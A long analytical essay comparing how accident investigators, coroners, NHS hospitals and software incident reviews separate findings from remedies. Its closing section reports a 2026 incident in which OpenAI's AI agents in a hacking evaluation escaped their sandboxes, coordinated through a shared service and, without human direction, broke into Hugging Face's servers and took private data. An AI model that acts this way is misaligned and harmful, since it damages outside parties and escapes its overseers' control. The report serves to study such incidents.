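It is easier to check whether a recommendation was carried out than whether it worked. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) advises US hospital risk managers to hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days and to audit whether action plans are followed consistently for 12 to 18 months. Such an audit can show that nurses still use a new checklist a year later, but not that the checklist has protected any patients.

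There is little evidence that completed recommendations reduce harm. None of the 11 studies in Lea's review reported comprehensively on whether similar incidents happened again. The most favourable result comes from a study of intensive care incidents at 47 US veterans' hospitals. Local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions as "much better" in 47% of cases and "better" in 37%. They rated 7% as making no difference and none as making things worse, and 8% had no rating or measurement. The managers were judging changes in their own hospitals, and their ratings did not measure how many patients were injured.

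Kellogg and colleagues found that staff at their hospital continued to leave sponges and other objects inside patients throughout the eight years studied, despite an analysis of each case. They blame the quality of the remedies, and they may be right. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so the 25 events amount to roughly one for every 11,000 operations, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the analyses.

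Events this rare make it very hard to tell whether a remedy worked at one hospital. If they happen independently at an average of about three a year, about 18% of years will have one or none by chance alone. A hospital that halved the rate would expect about six events in the two years before the change and three in the two years after it, and chance often produces a difference of that size. Hospital systems also record only a minority of incidents, so a successful remedy could seem to fail if the investigation encouraged staff to report more.

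Investigators sometimes have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a simulator study showing that trained operators notice a problem sooner. Such evidence is better than none, but *Recommendations* warns that people may use it to defend a remedy that more direct evidence casts doubt on.

Hibbert and colleagues suggest that hospitals spend less time investigating similar incidents individually and more time studying them together. The same approach would help test remedies. Twenty hospitals like the one in Kellogg's study would expect about 125 events in two years. If a remedy halved the rate, they would expect about 62 in the next two years, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. They would still need a comparison group, because hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad year and the following year would probably be better anyway. They could create one by introducing the remedy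 at ten randomly chosen hospitals before the other ten.

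## How official investigators join or separate findings and remedies

Nobody has run a trial like that on the investigating bodies themselves, so governments have had to decide who should propose remedies after a failure without such evidence. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommendations in the same report. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, rail and shipping accidents, describes safety issues and asks the organisations responsible what they will do about them, making formal recommendations only when needed. Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, must report a risk of further deaths but may not say how to remove it. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) study an incident and then, in a separate step, develop changes.

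| Body | Who first proposes a remedy | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The investigators | The addressee | The Board keeps the recommendation open and can press for it in public |
| ATSB | The organisation responsible for the issue | The same organisation | The bureau lists the issue as unaddressed and can issue a recommendation |
| Coroners in England and Wales | The recipient of the coroner's report | The recipient | The coroner has no further power |
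| NHS hospitals in England | A hospital team that includes the people who studied the incident | The hospital | The hospital's own leaders are accountable |

In every row of the table, the organisation that would have to make the change decides whether to make it. The arrangements differ mainly in who first proposes the change and how awkward it is for the organisation to do nothing.

### Recommendations in the accident report

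Annex 13, which sets the international rules for investigating aviation accidents, requires investigators to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an inquiry. The NTSB did so over Route 4. It also did so after TWA Flight 800 exploded, issuing one urgent recommendation and three others four years before it finished its investigation.

It is less clear how much of the remedy investigators should specify. *Issuing Safety Recommendations* (2008), an ICAO paper by France on behalf of 44 European states, proposed that investigators state an objective and let the addressee choose how to reach it. ICAO's manual now gives similar advice. For example, investigators could ask an airline to make sure crews notice low fuel in time, and let it choose between a new gauge and an audible warning.

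The European states also wanted each cause in a report to come with either a corrective action already taken or a recommendation. This would stop investigators from naming a cause without addressing it. But it would also give them a reason to leave out a cause if they couldn't think of a remedy, which is close to the stop rule that Rasmussen described. The states didn't want investigators to meet the requirement by recommending that people follow existing procedures. They called such recommendations useless, and suggested that widespread breaches might call for changes to the system.

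They advised investigators to discuss a draft with the addressee before issuing it, adding that "independence is not isolation". An airline, for example, can point out that a proposed gauge won't fit its aircraft. But investigators may also drop a good recommendation because the addressee dislikes it, as some of England's health investigators admitted doing.

In Britain the AAIB drafts a recommendation only if the safety issue remains. So even an agency that makes recommendations may give organisations a chance to act first, and the difference between British and Australian practice is partly one of degree. After the AAIB drafts a recommendation, a committee discusses whether the evidence supports the safety issue and whether the recommendation is addressed to the right body. This also lets colleagues question an investigator's favourite remedy, though they work for the same agency and may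 share the investigator's assumptions.

A body that recommends remedies may later investigate an accident in which one of them matters. Its investigators have a reason to emphasize the remedy's absence if the recipient refused it, or to look for other causes if the recipient adopted it and it failed. In the Washington inquiry, for example, the NTSB had to judge the importance of equipment it had wanted for half a century. A separate body would have fewer past recommendations to defend, but it might also know less about earlier warnings, and a record of refused recommendations can be important evidence that an agency knew about a danger.

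### Safety issues first in Australia

*Senate Inquiry, Hearing Program 4th Nov 2011* (Sarcs, 2013), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduced a submission in which the ATSB explained its policy to the Australian Senate. The bureau pointed out that it can't enforce recommendations, so issuing one may achieve nothing. It also thought the organisation responsible for a safety issue was generally best placed to decide how to deal with it. If the organisation learns of the issue during the investigation, it can act before the final report appears, and the report can then describe both the problem and the change.

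Not every finding becomes a safety issue. For example, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a collision between two sightseeing helicopters over the Gold Coast contained 27 findings and 12 safety issues, according to Australian Flying's *ATSB lifts aviation safety output in 2025*.

According to the submission, an issue stays open until the organisation has dealt with it adequately, or has made clear that it won't and explained why. If the organisation does too little, the bureau can issue a formal recommendation, but it said it rarely needed to. In the year to June 2012 it identified 28 "significant" safety issues and none in the more serious "critical" category. It judged that organisations had taken adequate action on 89% of the significant issues and partial action on another 4%, which works out to 25 issues and one issue respectively, leaving two others.

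These figures are encouraging, but the bureau was grading the responses to its own issues, and it was counting actions rather than accidents prevented.

The policy gives up some legal pressure. Under Australia's Transport Safety Investigation Act, anyone who receives a formal recommendation must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether they accept it, and give reasons if they don't. This requirement covers only recommendations, so an airline that is told about a safety issue could ignore it without breaching the requirement. The bureau then has to rely on publicity. In 2026 the ATSB website still listed safety issues that had not been addressed.

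Stating issues first also reduces, but doesn't remove, the bureau's stake in particular remedies. The bureau decides whether a response is adequate, so it may have to defend that judgement if a similar accident happens later. It can also encounter the effects of its earlier work. The Australian Government's *Committee Report into Aviation Accident Investigations* (2014) mentions that the Bureau of Meteorology upgraded its equipment on Norfolk Island, a remote Australian territory in the Pacific, following an ATSB report in 2000. Nine years after that report, the ATSB investigated an accident there in which weather information was central. Any permanent investigator is likely to face such situations, whether or not it writes recommendations, and this one isn't evidence of bias.

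### The dispute over Norfolk Island

On November 18, 2009, a Westwind jet operated by Pel-Air was making an air ambulance flight to Norfolk Island. Bad weather prevented it from landing and it didn't have enough fuel to go elsewhere, so the crew ditched it in the sea. All six people aboard survived.

The ATSB published its report in August 2012, nearly three years after the accident. It identified two safety issues: the available guidance on planning fuel and using weather updates was too general, and Pel-Air's procedures, although consistent with the regulations, didn't do enough to manage the risks of medical flights to remote islands. The report contained no formal recommendations. Martin Dolan, the bureau's chief commissioner, told senators that the bureau sent a draft to the organisations involved, asked what they had done or would do, and only then decided whether it needed to recommend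 anything more.

A Senate committee investigated the bureau's work and published its report, Parliament of Australia's *Aviation accident investigations* (2013), the following May. Australian Aviation's *Senate committee hands down poor verdict on performance of safety regulator* (2013) described the report as a near-unprecedented attack on the country's aviation safety authorities. It has one part on the missing recommendations and another on a safety issue that the bureau had graded critical and then downgraded. The senators were convinced that the changes Pel-Air and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), made after the accident would have greatly reduced the risk if made earlier, and they thought the bureau had concentrated too much on the pilot.

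The downgrading matters because an issue-first policy depends heavily on how investigators grade the issues, and a low grade can weaken the response to a problem before anyone has discussed a remedy. The bureau's target was for organisations to act on every critical issue but only 70% of the significant ones. An extract in *Senate PelAir report recommendations 2&3* records the senators' concern that the bureau's method would have rated the consequences no higher than "moderate" even if all six people had died.

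In *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report*, Creampuff (2012), an anonymous critic on the pilots' forum, argued that the bureau could both encourage early action and make recommendations. A willing organisation can act as soon as it learns of an issue, and the bureau can then issue the recommendation and close it. An unwilling one will probably ignore both the issue and the recommendation, but if it rejects a recommendation, that goes on the public record. Creampuff also suspected that organisations may act early because they expect a recommendation if they don't. If so, the bureau's 89% depends partly on its readiness to issue recommendations, and the figure could fall if organisations came to think it would never issue them.

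The same critic doubted that the safety issues had caused Pel-Air to change. The company had just lost an aircraft, CASA had audited it, and its insurers had probably complained. It had good reason to make changes regardless of what the ATSB wrote, so its response is weak evidence for either approach. Creampuff also asked who was dealing with the life vests and the procedure for launching the life raft. An issue-first system works badly for hazards that investigators don't raise as an issue for somebody to answer.

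The senators proposed a compromise that would have kept much of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) approach. Parliament of Australia's *List of Recommendations* proposes that the ATSB recommend any action an organisation hasn't completed by the time the report appears, and that the report explain any action the organisation has completed. The government supported this in principle, and the ATSB agreed to review its policy after Canada's Transportation Safety Board had examined the ATSB's methods. The government was less supportive of a proposed time limit after which an agency would have to explain itself to the minister, because ministerial intervention could undermine the safety agencies' independence.

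One of the senators' recommendations shows why knowledge of the operation matters. They wanted the pilots' handbook to warn that conditions at Norfolk Island can change rapidly and differ from the forecast. The government replied that a warning about one airport could suggest to pilots that forecasts were more reliable everywhere else. The objection is sensible, and somebody who had studied only the Norfolk Island accident might not have thought of it. But it may not have justified leaving the warning out, since the handbook could have warned about several airports.

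The senators also wanted the bureau to reopen its investigation and look harder at the company, the regulator and the wider system. In March 2014 the Australian Government reported the bureau's view that there was no significant new evidence and that reopening the case would take investigators away from other work. But after the Canadian review, the bureau reopened the investigation in December 2014 and published a second report in 2017.

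The case is a poor test of whether an issue-first policy weakens an investigation, because the bureau may have lacked important evidence. According to AVweb, the senators found that CASA had not given the bureau documents showing that it knew of continuing problems in Pel-Air's operation. An investigator who intended to write recommendations would have missed those documents too. Parliament of Australia's *Regulatory issues* makes clear that the senators expected the bureau to examine the regulator as well, which is hard when the regulator holds the evidence. *Additional Comments by Senator Nick Xenophon* notes that the investigation focused on systemic issues at first, and that the reason for the later change was open to conjecture.

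Still, the dispute is some evidence that separating findings from remedies isn't enough to ensure a broad inquiry. The bureau's investigators didn't have to attach a recommendation to every cause, so in theory they were free to pursue causes that had no convenient remedy. The senators nevertheless thought the inquiry had been too narrow.

The case also does not show whether a formal recommendation would have led to faster action. In August 2013 CASA proposed stricter rules for air ambulance flights, including more training for pilots and better equipment. The proposal came a year after the bureau's report but less than three months after the Senate's, and CASA was still considering comments on it in March 2014. The accident, the two safety issues and the political pressure may all have contributed to the proposal.

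The ATSB could also have warned people earlier than it did, whatever its policy on remedies. In September 2026, after six incidents at Sydney Airport, its head defended the time that investigations take, saying that "speed cannot come at the expense of accuracy" (Australian Aviation, *'Quick answers' not the aim in Sydney probe, says ATSB boss*, 2026). The need for accuracy is a good reason to take time over the final account of what happened, but a weaker reason to hold back a safety issue that the investigators have already established. Publishing an issue alone should also take less work than publishing it with a recommendation.

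### Coroners may not name the remedy

An inquest is a coroner's inquiry into who died and when, where and how. If the coroner learns anything that suggests a continuing risk of other deaths, and thinks somebody should act, the coroner must by law report it to a person or organisation with the power to do so. The Chief Coroner's guidance, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), describes the coroner's function as "to identify points of concern, not to prescribe solutions".

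Suppose a patient died because nurses on a long ward didn't hear an alarm. The coroner can report that staff don't hear alarms from the far beds and ask the hospital to review its procedures, but cannot tell it to buy louder alarms or say what the review should conclude. The standard form, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *PFD Report Template* (2026), states that there is a significant risk of future deaths unless the recipient acts, without specifying the action.

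Coroners can report a danger they come across even if it didn't help cause the death they are investigating. After the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, for example, a coroner raised concerns about the emotional trauma of survivors. The NTSB did much the same when it reported the Black Hawk's missing ADS-B broadcast.

A coroner's view of possible remedies can still influence what they report, although the separation looks nearly complete. The guidance allows coroners to consider what is practical, including whether the recipient is likely to have the resources to act. A coroner who thinks a hospital can't afford any solution may decide not to report the concern. That would be worse for later readers than a report that included both the concern and the high cost of a solution. The courts have also accepted that two coroners could reasonably disagree, on the same facts, about whether anyone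 should act, so whether a report exists depends partly on who held the inquest.

The coroner's choice of recipient can also narrow the remedies. A new national standard for alarms is less likely if the coroner writes only to the hospital than if the health department also receives the report. Coroners can reduce this effect by writing to several bodies, and the guidance suggests that they contact a national body if a hospital has fixed a problem that others may share.

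Coroners gain independence because they have no remedy to defend. If someone later dies on the same ward, nobody can blame the coroner for recommending the wrong alarm. They are also judges, with no hospital to run or budget to protect. But they often know much less about how the organization works than the recipient of their report does, and the guidance discourages them from prolonging an inquest to hear extensive evidence that bears only on preventing future deaths.

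The recipient must reply within 56 days, either describing its actions and a timetable or explaining why it won't act. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2026), coroners do not assess whether replies are adequate, can't impose penalties, and would exceed their powers by chasing a missing reply. They can write to the family to say that the recipient has broken the law, and send the recipient a copy, but under the guidance they should not express frustration. Twice a year, the Chief Coroner publishes the names of organisations that fail to reply.

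Publication embarrasses organisations that don't reply, but it does less to prevent inadequate replies. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* points out that nobody has the job of checking the responses. The law firm TLT argues that the system relies too heavily on goodwill and reputational pressure. The coroner can forward an inadequate reply to a regulator or another body that might find it useful, but that body can also decide to do nothing. If the rule against prescribing remedies exists to protect the coroner's role as a judge, it needn't keep others from getting involved. A separate body could check the replies without asking coroners to choose remedies.

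Delay affects coroners differently from accident investigators. Organisations have often made changes by the time an inquest finishes. If the changes are sufficient, the coroner no longer has grounds to send that organisation a report. This avoids pointless reports, but a count of reports will miss some problems that an investigation helped to correct. When a risk is urgent and narrow enough to consider by itself, the coroner can report it before the inquest ends.

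### Hospitals develop safety actions in a second step

Since 2022, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* has been replacing the NHS's earlier rules on serious incidents. Hospitals and other organisations that provide care under the NHS's standard contract must use it. They study an incident through a "learning response", which may be a full investigation or a shorter team discussion. They must not use a learning response to assign blame, decide whether anyone could have prevented the harm, or establish the cause of a death.

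NHS investigators identify "areas for improvement", a term close to "safety issues". NHS England's *Safety action development guide* (2022) avoids the word "recommendations" to make people less likely to jump to a solution. It warns against writing that a ward needs more staff or doesn't have enough syringe drivers (pumps that deliver medicine slowly), because both statements assume a remedy. It is better to write "It is difficult for staff to log on to the electronic system", because the hospital might respond with faster computers, simpler passwords or a task that doesn't require logging on. People can also agree that logging on is difficult while disagreeing about what to do.

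The team develops "safety actions", the guide's term for remedies, only after that. It draws up many possible actions and scores them on six criteria, including cost and benefit, effectiveness and staff acceptance. Where possible, it should test an action in practice or in a simulation. It should also decide beforehand when it would abandon the action, so that nobody continues with a failed idea just because they have already worked on it. This is far more guidance on remedies than Lundberg and his colleagues found in most investigation manuals, and it may be more useful than the change of vocabulary.

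The learning response team produces its findings first and then helps to develop the actions, so the two stages are not fully separate. This lets the team use its knowledge of the incident when developing the actions. A newcomer might suggest simpler passwords without knowing that staff had already written theirs on the wall. But people who know they will soon have to choose an action may start thinking about it while they are still interviewing witnesses. For local problems, the same report may contain both the findings and the actions, so readers can't easily tell whether the team completed the findings before it started on the actions.

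The guide also has something like a stop rule. It says that staff will never understand a problem completely and should be comfortable with a "good enough" understanding. Unlike Rasmussen's third reason for stopping, this rule doesn't depend on having a cure. But it is vague, because staff still have to decide what the understanding must be good enough for.

Authority matters again in another part of the guide, where the team sorts problems by whether it can control them, influence them or must pass them up to someone else. The guide warns that large problems can drain a local team's energy and advises it to concentrate on improvements it can make. That is good practical advice, but across many separate incidents it could produce a long list of small local changes and no change to staffing. NHS England's answer is to record the wider problem, which at least keeps it on record after the local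 team has finished, and to deal with it in a safety improvement plan along with findings from similar incidents.

Hospitals may not act on these plans. Helen Hughes, who leads the charity Patient Safety Learning, said that the content of early response plans suggested hospitals needed to do more to turn learning into action. Under the framework, hospital leaders are accountable for the quality of each learning response and don't need the local NHS board that oversees care in the area to approve their reports. Regulators and these boards look at how well the hospital's whole process works.

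Under this arrangement, the investigators already know how the hospital works, and the people who find a problem may be able to fix it the same week. But they aren't independent of the organisation they are investigating. If understaffing contributed to a death, the leaders who decided the staffing levels also oversee the inquiry and decide whether to hire anyone. Separating findings from remedies doesn't solve this, because both steps still take place inside the same hospital. An outside body might be less afraid to criticise the leaders, but it would have to learn how the ward works and would still need them to pay for the staff.

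These official processes are also less separate in practice than in principle. England's national health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of learning response a hospital chooses. A hospital might therefore carry out a full investigation because it expects an inquest, even though establishing the cause of death is the coroner's job and the framework excludes it from the hospital's role.

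### Why comparing the bodies can't isolate the effect of separation

The investigating bodies differ in scope, time, staff, money, legal powers and public attention, so comparing how often their work leads to change would not show the effect of how they divide findings from remedies. The NTSB spent a year on the Washington collision, while a coroner usually examines a single death and a hospital team may have a few meetings. If the NTSB achieves more than coroners do, it may be because plane crashes get more news coverage.

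Investigation bodies also differ in what they count. Suppose investigators find one hazard on a runway and recommend new lights and new markings. The airport installs the lights, which remove most of the danger, but refuses the markings. For the same response, a body that counts recommendations would report 50% acceptance, while a body that counts safety issues could report that the airport had adequately addressed 100% of them.

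Recommendations are also less likely to be accepted when an agency saves them for issues that organisations haven't resolved. Of the ATSB's 28 significant issues in 2011–12, three remained wholly or partly unresolved. If the bureau had issued recommendations on those three and organisations had accepted only one, its acceptance rate would have been 33%, even though organisations would have dealt with 26 of the 28 issues. An agency that issued a recommendation on every issue could have a much higher acceptance rate without getting more issues resolved.

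Comparing the ATSB's work before and after it changed its policy would remove some of these differences. Senior officials told the senators in 2012 that the practice of waiting for organisations' responses was only about four years old. But the Senate inquiry also examined other changes in the bureau's organisation and expertise, any of which could have affected its work. The bureau would also need a measure that meant the same thing before and after the change, such as whether a hazard was still present a year after investigators identified it.

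In a fairer test, one agency would randomly choose half of its new safety issues to send with a recommendation and send the rest without one. Assessors who didn't know which organisations had received recommendations could then check whether the hazards remained. The ATSB would need about 115 issues in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 89% and 75% of hazards resolved. At 28 significant issues a year, that would take around eight years, and longer if several issues came from the same accident. The trial would show only whether recommendations lead organisations to act. To test whether having to write recommendations changes which causes investigators find, the agency would have to assign whole investigations at random before anyone began collecting evidence.

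## The dispute over action items in software incident reviews

Software companies could test more easily than accident agencies could whether to separate findings from remedies, because their systems fail often and a team can run its next inquiry differently. That inquiry is usually a post-incident review, a meeting within days of an outage or other serious failure in which engineers reconstruct what happened. Many companies call both the meeting and its written record a postmortem. Teams hold reviews to prevent a repetition and to learn how their systems behave, since nobody at a large company understands all of its software. Most reviews produce action items, which are tasks for a person or team, such as adding an alarm or fixing a bug. Engineers disagree about whether the meeting should discuss these tasks.

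In *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill*, J. Paul Reed describes a typical review. A group meets for an hour and goes through the cost of the outage and what people did. Then someone notices that ten minutes are left, and the group brainstorms a list of fixes. In survey data Reed reports, 91% of respondents considered collecting and recording such fixes the core purpose of these meetings and the resulting documents.

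### Google's joined practice

*Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) describes how Google combines causes and remedies in one document. Many teams then hold a review that covers the timeline and root cause first, then the lessons, and finally the action items. The reviewers check fixes that the team proposed before the group had finished discussing the causes.

Google sorts action items into five categories: investigate, mitigate, repair, detect and prevent. If a faulty configuration file takes down a service, engineers might go back to the old file, restore lost data, add an alarm for when more than 1% of requests fail, and write an automatic check that rejects faulty files. Going through the categories makes it harder to stop at the first familiar fix. But under Google's checklist, each lesson should also have at least one action item, a rule with the same drawback as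 the European states' proposal to pair every cause with a remedy.

Each action item gets a priority from P0 to P3, based on the risk that the failure will recur if nobody does the work. If users noticed the failure, the postmortem must contain at least one P0 or P1 item. This makes it harder for a team to dismiss a serious outage, although a team without a good remedy could comply by giving a weak one a high priority.

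In thousands of Google postmortems, the most common shortcoming was lack of follow-up. Teams closed high-priority action items faster on average, but open P1 items were almost as old as open P3 items. A high priority apparently makes little difference to a task that a team hasn't finished early on. Lunney and colleagues recommend giving every item an owner and having senior managers review progress. Their figures cover how quickly teams finish tasks, and don't show whether drafting the tasks early affected which causes the teams found.

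### Hochstein's case for leaving action items out

In *Why I don’t like discussing action items during incident reviews*, Lorin Hochstein (2024), an engineer at Airbnb, argues that a review is a rare chance for people from many teams to see how the whole system works. Because the meeting has a fixed length, discussing action items leaves less time for understanding what happened. He expects the team to discuss the tasks later anyway, for example when it plans the next quarter, but says nobody will bring the same people together again to learn, because the company will have moved on to other things. He also thinks that understanding the system better leads to better action items, while discussing action items doesn't improve understanding. If he is right on all these points, the whole meeting should be spent on learning.

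The argument is strongest for large meetings. If 30 people spend 20 minutes on the details of tasks that only five of them will carry out, the other 25 spend a combined total of more than eight hours listening to plans for someone else's work. Hochstein suspects that companies want a list anyway because learning is invisible, while a list shows that an expensive meeting produced something. A list also reassures people after an incident has reminded them that they don't fully control their system.

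Hochstein's claim that learning won't happen later is too strong. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes engineers at a large technology company who had finished their formal report on a failure that affected millions of users. The report summarised a key lesson as "configuration is code", and at a team lunch in the winter of 2018 the engineers were still debating what that meant for the organisation. But the example covers only one team, and Hochstein is mainly concerned with people from other teams, who probably weren't at the lunch.

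Hochstein also wants to keep speculation such as "if there had been an alert" out of reviews. A review that identifies contributing factors can't avoid all such speculation, because saying that a configuration change contributed to an outage means that things would probably have gone better without it. But the review can still postpone discussing alerts that nobody has built.

But leaving action items off the agenda doesn't stop people from thinking about them. Hochstein mentions that teams have often completed several action items before the review begins. Those teams have already acted on an explanation of the incident, which could bias their account even if nobody mentions a remedy in the meeting.

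### The reply from incident.io

A co-founder of incident.io, a company that sells software for managing incidents, replied to Hochstein in *Why I like discussing actions items in incident reviews*. He wants people to suggest improvements as they think of them, because he thinks suggestions arise naturally while a group reconstructs events and holding them back feels forced. Like Hochstein, he doesn't want detailed planning in the meeting.

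In one of his examples, an engineer says that a step was missing from the runbook, the written instructions for operating a system, and suggests adding it. This prompts someone to ask whether people should be following the runbook without understanding each step. In another, someone suggests upgrading a database because the fault affects only the version they use, and the group then asks why they are running such an old version.

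Discussing a proposed fix can reveal a connection between systems. If one team proposes an upgrade, another may object that an old application depends on the current version. The group could easily have reconstructed the whole outage without anyone mentioning that application. This is a good counterexample to Hochstein's claim that discussing action items doesn't improve understanding, though it doesn't show that such discoveries are common enough to justify the time.

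The two writers also have different meetings in mind. Hochstein values a large and varied audience. The co-founder would generally invite only people who were involved or have something to contribute, because admitting a mistake is harder in front of half the engineering department. The co-founder accepts that only a few people at a large review may care about the action items, and suggests that Hochstein has seen more large reviews at Netflix and Airbnb. At a meeting of six people who all use the same database, everyone may need to hear about the upgrade. So each writer may be right about the reviews he usually attends.

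They agree that action items reassure people, but the co-founder doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Executives, customers and regulators, in his view, have good reason to ask what will change. He admits that outside pressure can lead teams to invent tasks to appease someone, but he would rather improve the process than give up action items.

### Putting off the discussion

In 2026 the consulting practice Great Circle proposed a compromise for teams that hold only one meeting. The facilitator announces that the group will defer action items until the last fifteen minutes. If someone suggests a new alarm before then, the facilitator asks them to write it down and returns to the incident. Where possible, the team should leave action items until 24 hours after the meeting. The discussion should identify what needs attention without proposing solutions, because the people best placed to design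 a fix may not be in the room. The team would then produce something close to safety issues, as hospitals do under the NHS framework.

The idea of waiting to decide on fixes is older. The *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016), written for the online marketplace Etsy, suggests spending 35 to 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting on the timeline while people write down their ideas for fixes. The group then discusses what it has learned and brainstorms improvements. About two working days later, a few people who know the systems meet again to decide which ideas are viable.

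Allspaw and colleagues write that most early ideas turn out to be moot once the group knows the fuller story. If so, discussing them immediately would usually waste time. A facilitator could check this with a count of how many written ideas still apply by then, but the guide doesn't include one.

Writing down a suggestion preserves it, but the group may miss the question it would have prompted. In the runbook example, if the facilitator only says "write that down", the group might not ask whether the engineer understood the instructions. A good facilitator could let people ask that question and postpone only the choice of a fix.

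Saving action items for the last fifteen minutes also risks the rush that critics of ordinary reviews complain about. *Findings From The Field* (Allspaw, 2020) describes meetings in which someone announces that ten or fifteen minutes remain and the group hurries to come up with tasks. A second meeting avoids this if it takes place. Urgent repairs needn't wait for either meeting, and many Google teams start them before the postmortem.

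Great Circle cites the NTSB in support of separation, saying investigation, discussion and recommendations are distinct phases there. The Washington inquiry does not fit this description well, because the Board made its urgent request about Route 4 long before it finished investigating.

### Why a review is a poor place to set priorities

Some engineers are willing to discuss fixes in a review but think the group shouldn't commit to them there, because it isn't comparing them with the team's other work. Suppose a review produces a plan to spend two weeks rebuilding the tool that caused an outage. The same team may also have to repair a flaw that could expose customers' data. Someone comparing the two jobs might put the data flaw first, but people at the review are thinking about the outage, and the product manager who knows about the other work may not be there. The group could instead list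 its ideas as candidates for the team's next planning session.

The co-founder of incident.io largely agrees. He warns that the latest problem can seem the most important just because it is recent, and he wants teams to weigh each action against their other work before committing to it. Google's priority levels don't reflect this comparison, since they measure the risk of repeating one kind of incident. A P0 item may deserve immediate attention, but the label alone doesn't show that it matters more than the data flaw.

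Teams may also drop action items during planning sessions if new features always seem more attractive. Teams can set deadlines to prevent this, but PagerDuty's *Post-incident reviews* warns that if every action item has the same time limit, people will design tasks to fit it. It recommends setting dates individually and letting the people who will do the work decide what the tasks should be.

A team may also reasonably decide to do nothing. Lunney and colleagues write that a team that leaves its action items open is implicitly accepting a repeat of the same outage. At a company that Reed studied, teams could openly accept a series of small outages if they could recover quickly and had more important work to do.

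### What practitioners' experience can show

There seems to be no published trial comparing these formats, whether by the quality of the action items, the number teams complete or the failures that follow. The case for each rests mostly on experienced practitioners' accounts of their own organisations and clients, and some of these practitioners sell related products or services. PagerDuty and incident.io both sell incident software, but PagerDuty recommends a separate meeting for action items, so selling such software doesn't determine the advice. Allspaw and Great Circle sell expertise in incident analysis, and would benefit if more companies thought that learning from incidents required special skill.

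Allspaw said in a talk that action items will "necessarily be better" if a team waits even a day, and compared the delay to solving a difficult bug while out for a walk. Great Circle claims that waiting leads to "fewer and better" action items, but gives no figures. Maier's experiments offer some indirect support for delaying solutions, though his groups weren't investigating failures in their own work.

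Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* describes how the non-profit changed the format of its incident reviews. The reviews were officially about learning, but the author admits to still focusing on action items in practice. After a session with Allspaw, the team began collecting ideas in the meeting and leaving the tracked tasks to a follow-up session. The article does not report the results of the change.

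In *A Post Incident Review Review*, Tom Partington (2022) says that repeat incidents are rare at his company, ANZx, whose reviews don't create or track action items. ANZx has more than 1,000 people and works in a highly regulated industry, which suggests that a large company can manage without a formal list. But this is weak evidence that the format prevents failures. PagerDuty argues that exactly the same incident will probably never happen again whatever a company does, so repeats may be rare under any format. ANZx's reviews also still cover remedies. According to the ground rules in Partington's slides, participants spend the second half of the meeting discussing lessons and brainstorming improvements.

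Reed collected more systematic evidence by observing twelve engineers from three teams at one company for three months. The teams were expected to identify their fixes before the review and could set their own priorities, so the meeting could focus on how people had understood the system and what pressures they faced. In one case, a security engineer had disabled some options in a networking library used throughout the company, and another team's service failed when it deployed a new version days later. The analysis showed that the security team didn't know which versions of the library were in use, so it began tracking them and talking to teams that still used old ones. This could prevent many more problems than repairing one service.

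But Reed chose the company because it was already performing well, and he had no comparison group. Its engineers may have been able to spend less time on action items because they were unusually good at completing them. A team that rarely finishes its action items might do worse with the same format.

Companies admired for their incident reviews usually publish their policies, but *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) notes that they rarely share engineers' experiences or say whether lasting learning follows. More data are becoming available. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) comes with a public dataset on changes made after incidents at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The company incident.io says it has analysed 13,000 incidents and 14,000 follow-up actions to see what takes up time after an incident. To use such records to compare review formats,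 researchers would also need to know how each team ran its reviews and why it chose that approach.

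## The investigations of the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Software companies rarely publish enough about a failure for outsiders to compare two investigations of it. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI and a team of three outside researchers published separate reports on the same incident. The researchers described what OpenAI's AI agents had done but left out remedies, while OpenAI explained the causes and announced its remedies in one document. Like the official bodies, the two groups also differed in their questions, evidence and interests.

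An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent got a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It also left out several of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

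The isolation failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared service inside OpenAI, and some reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. No human had directed them to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents with the attack.

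### Three investigators and six days

The outside team came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, another independent research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI for six days and agreed on seven questions with the company. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they wrote down, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, requested by OpenAI, was whether the nature of the test had contributed.

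The team's scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would help. This kept the investigation strictly separate from the choice of remedies, since the investigators had none to propose or defend. But OpenAI, which had to choose the remedies, also had a large say in what the investigators could examine. It set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

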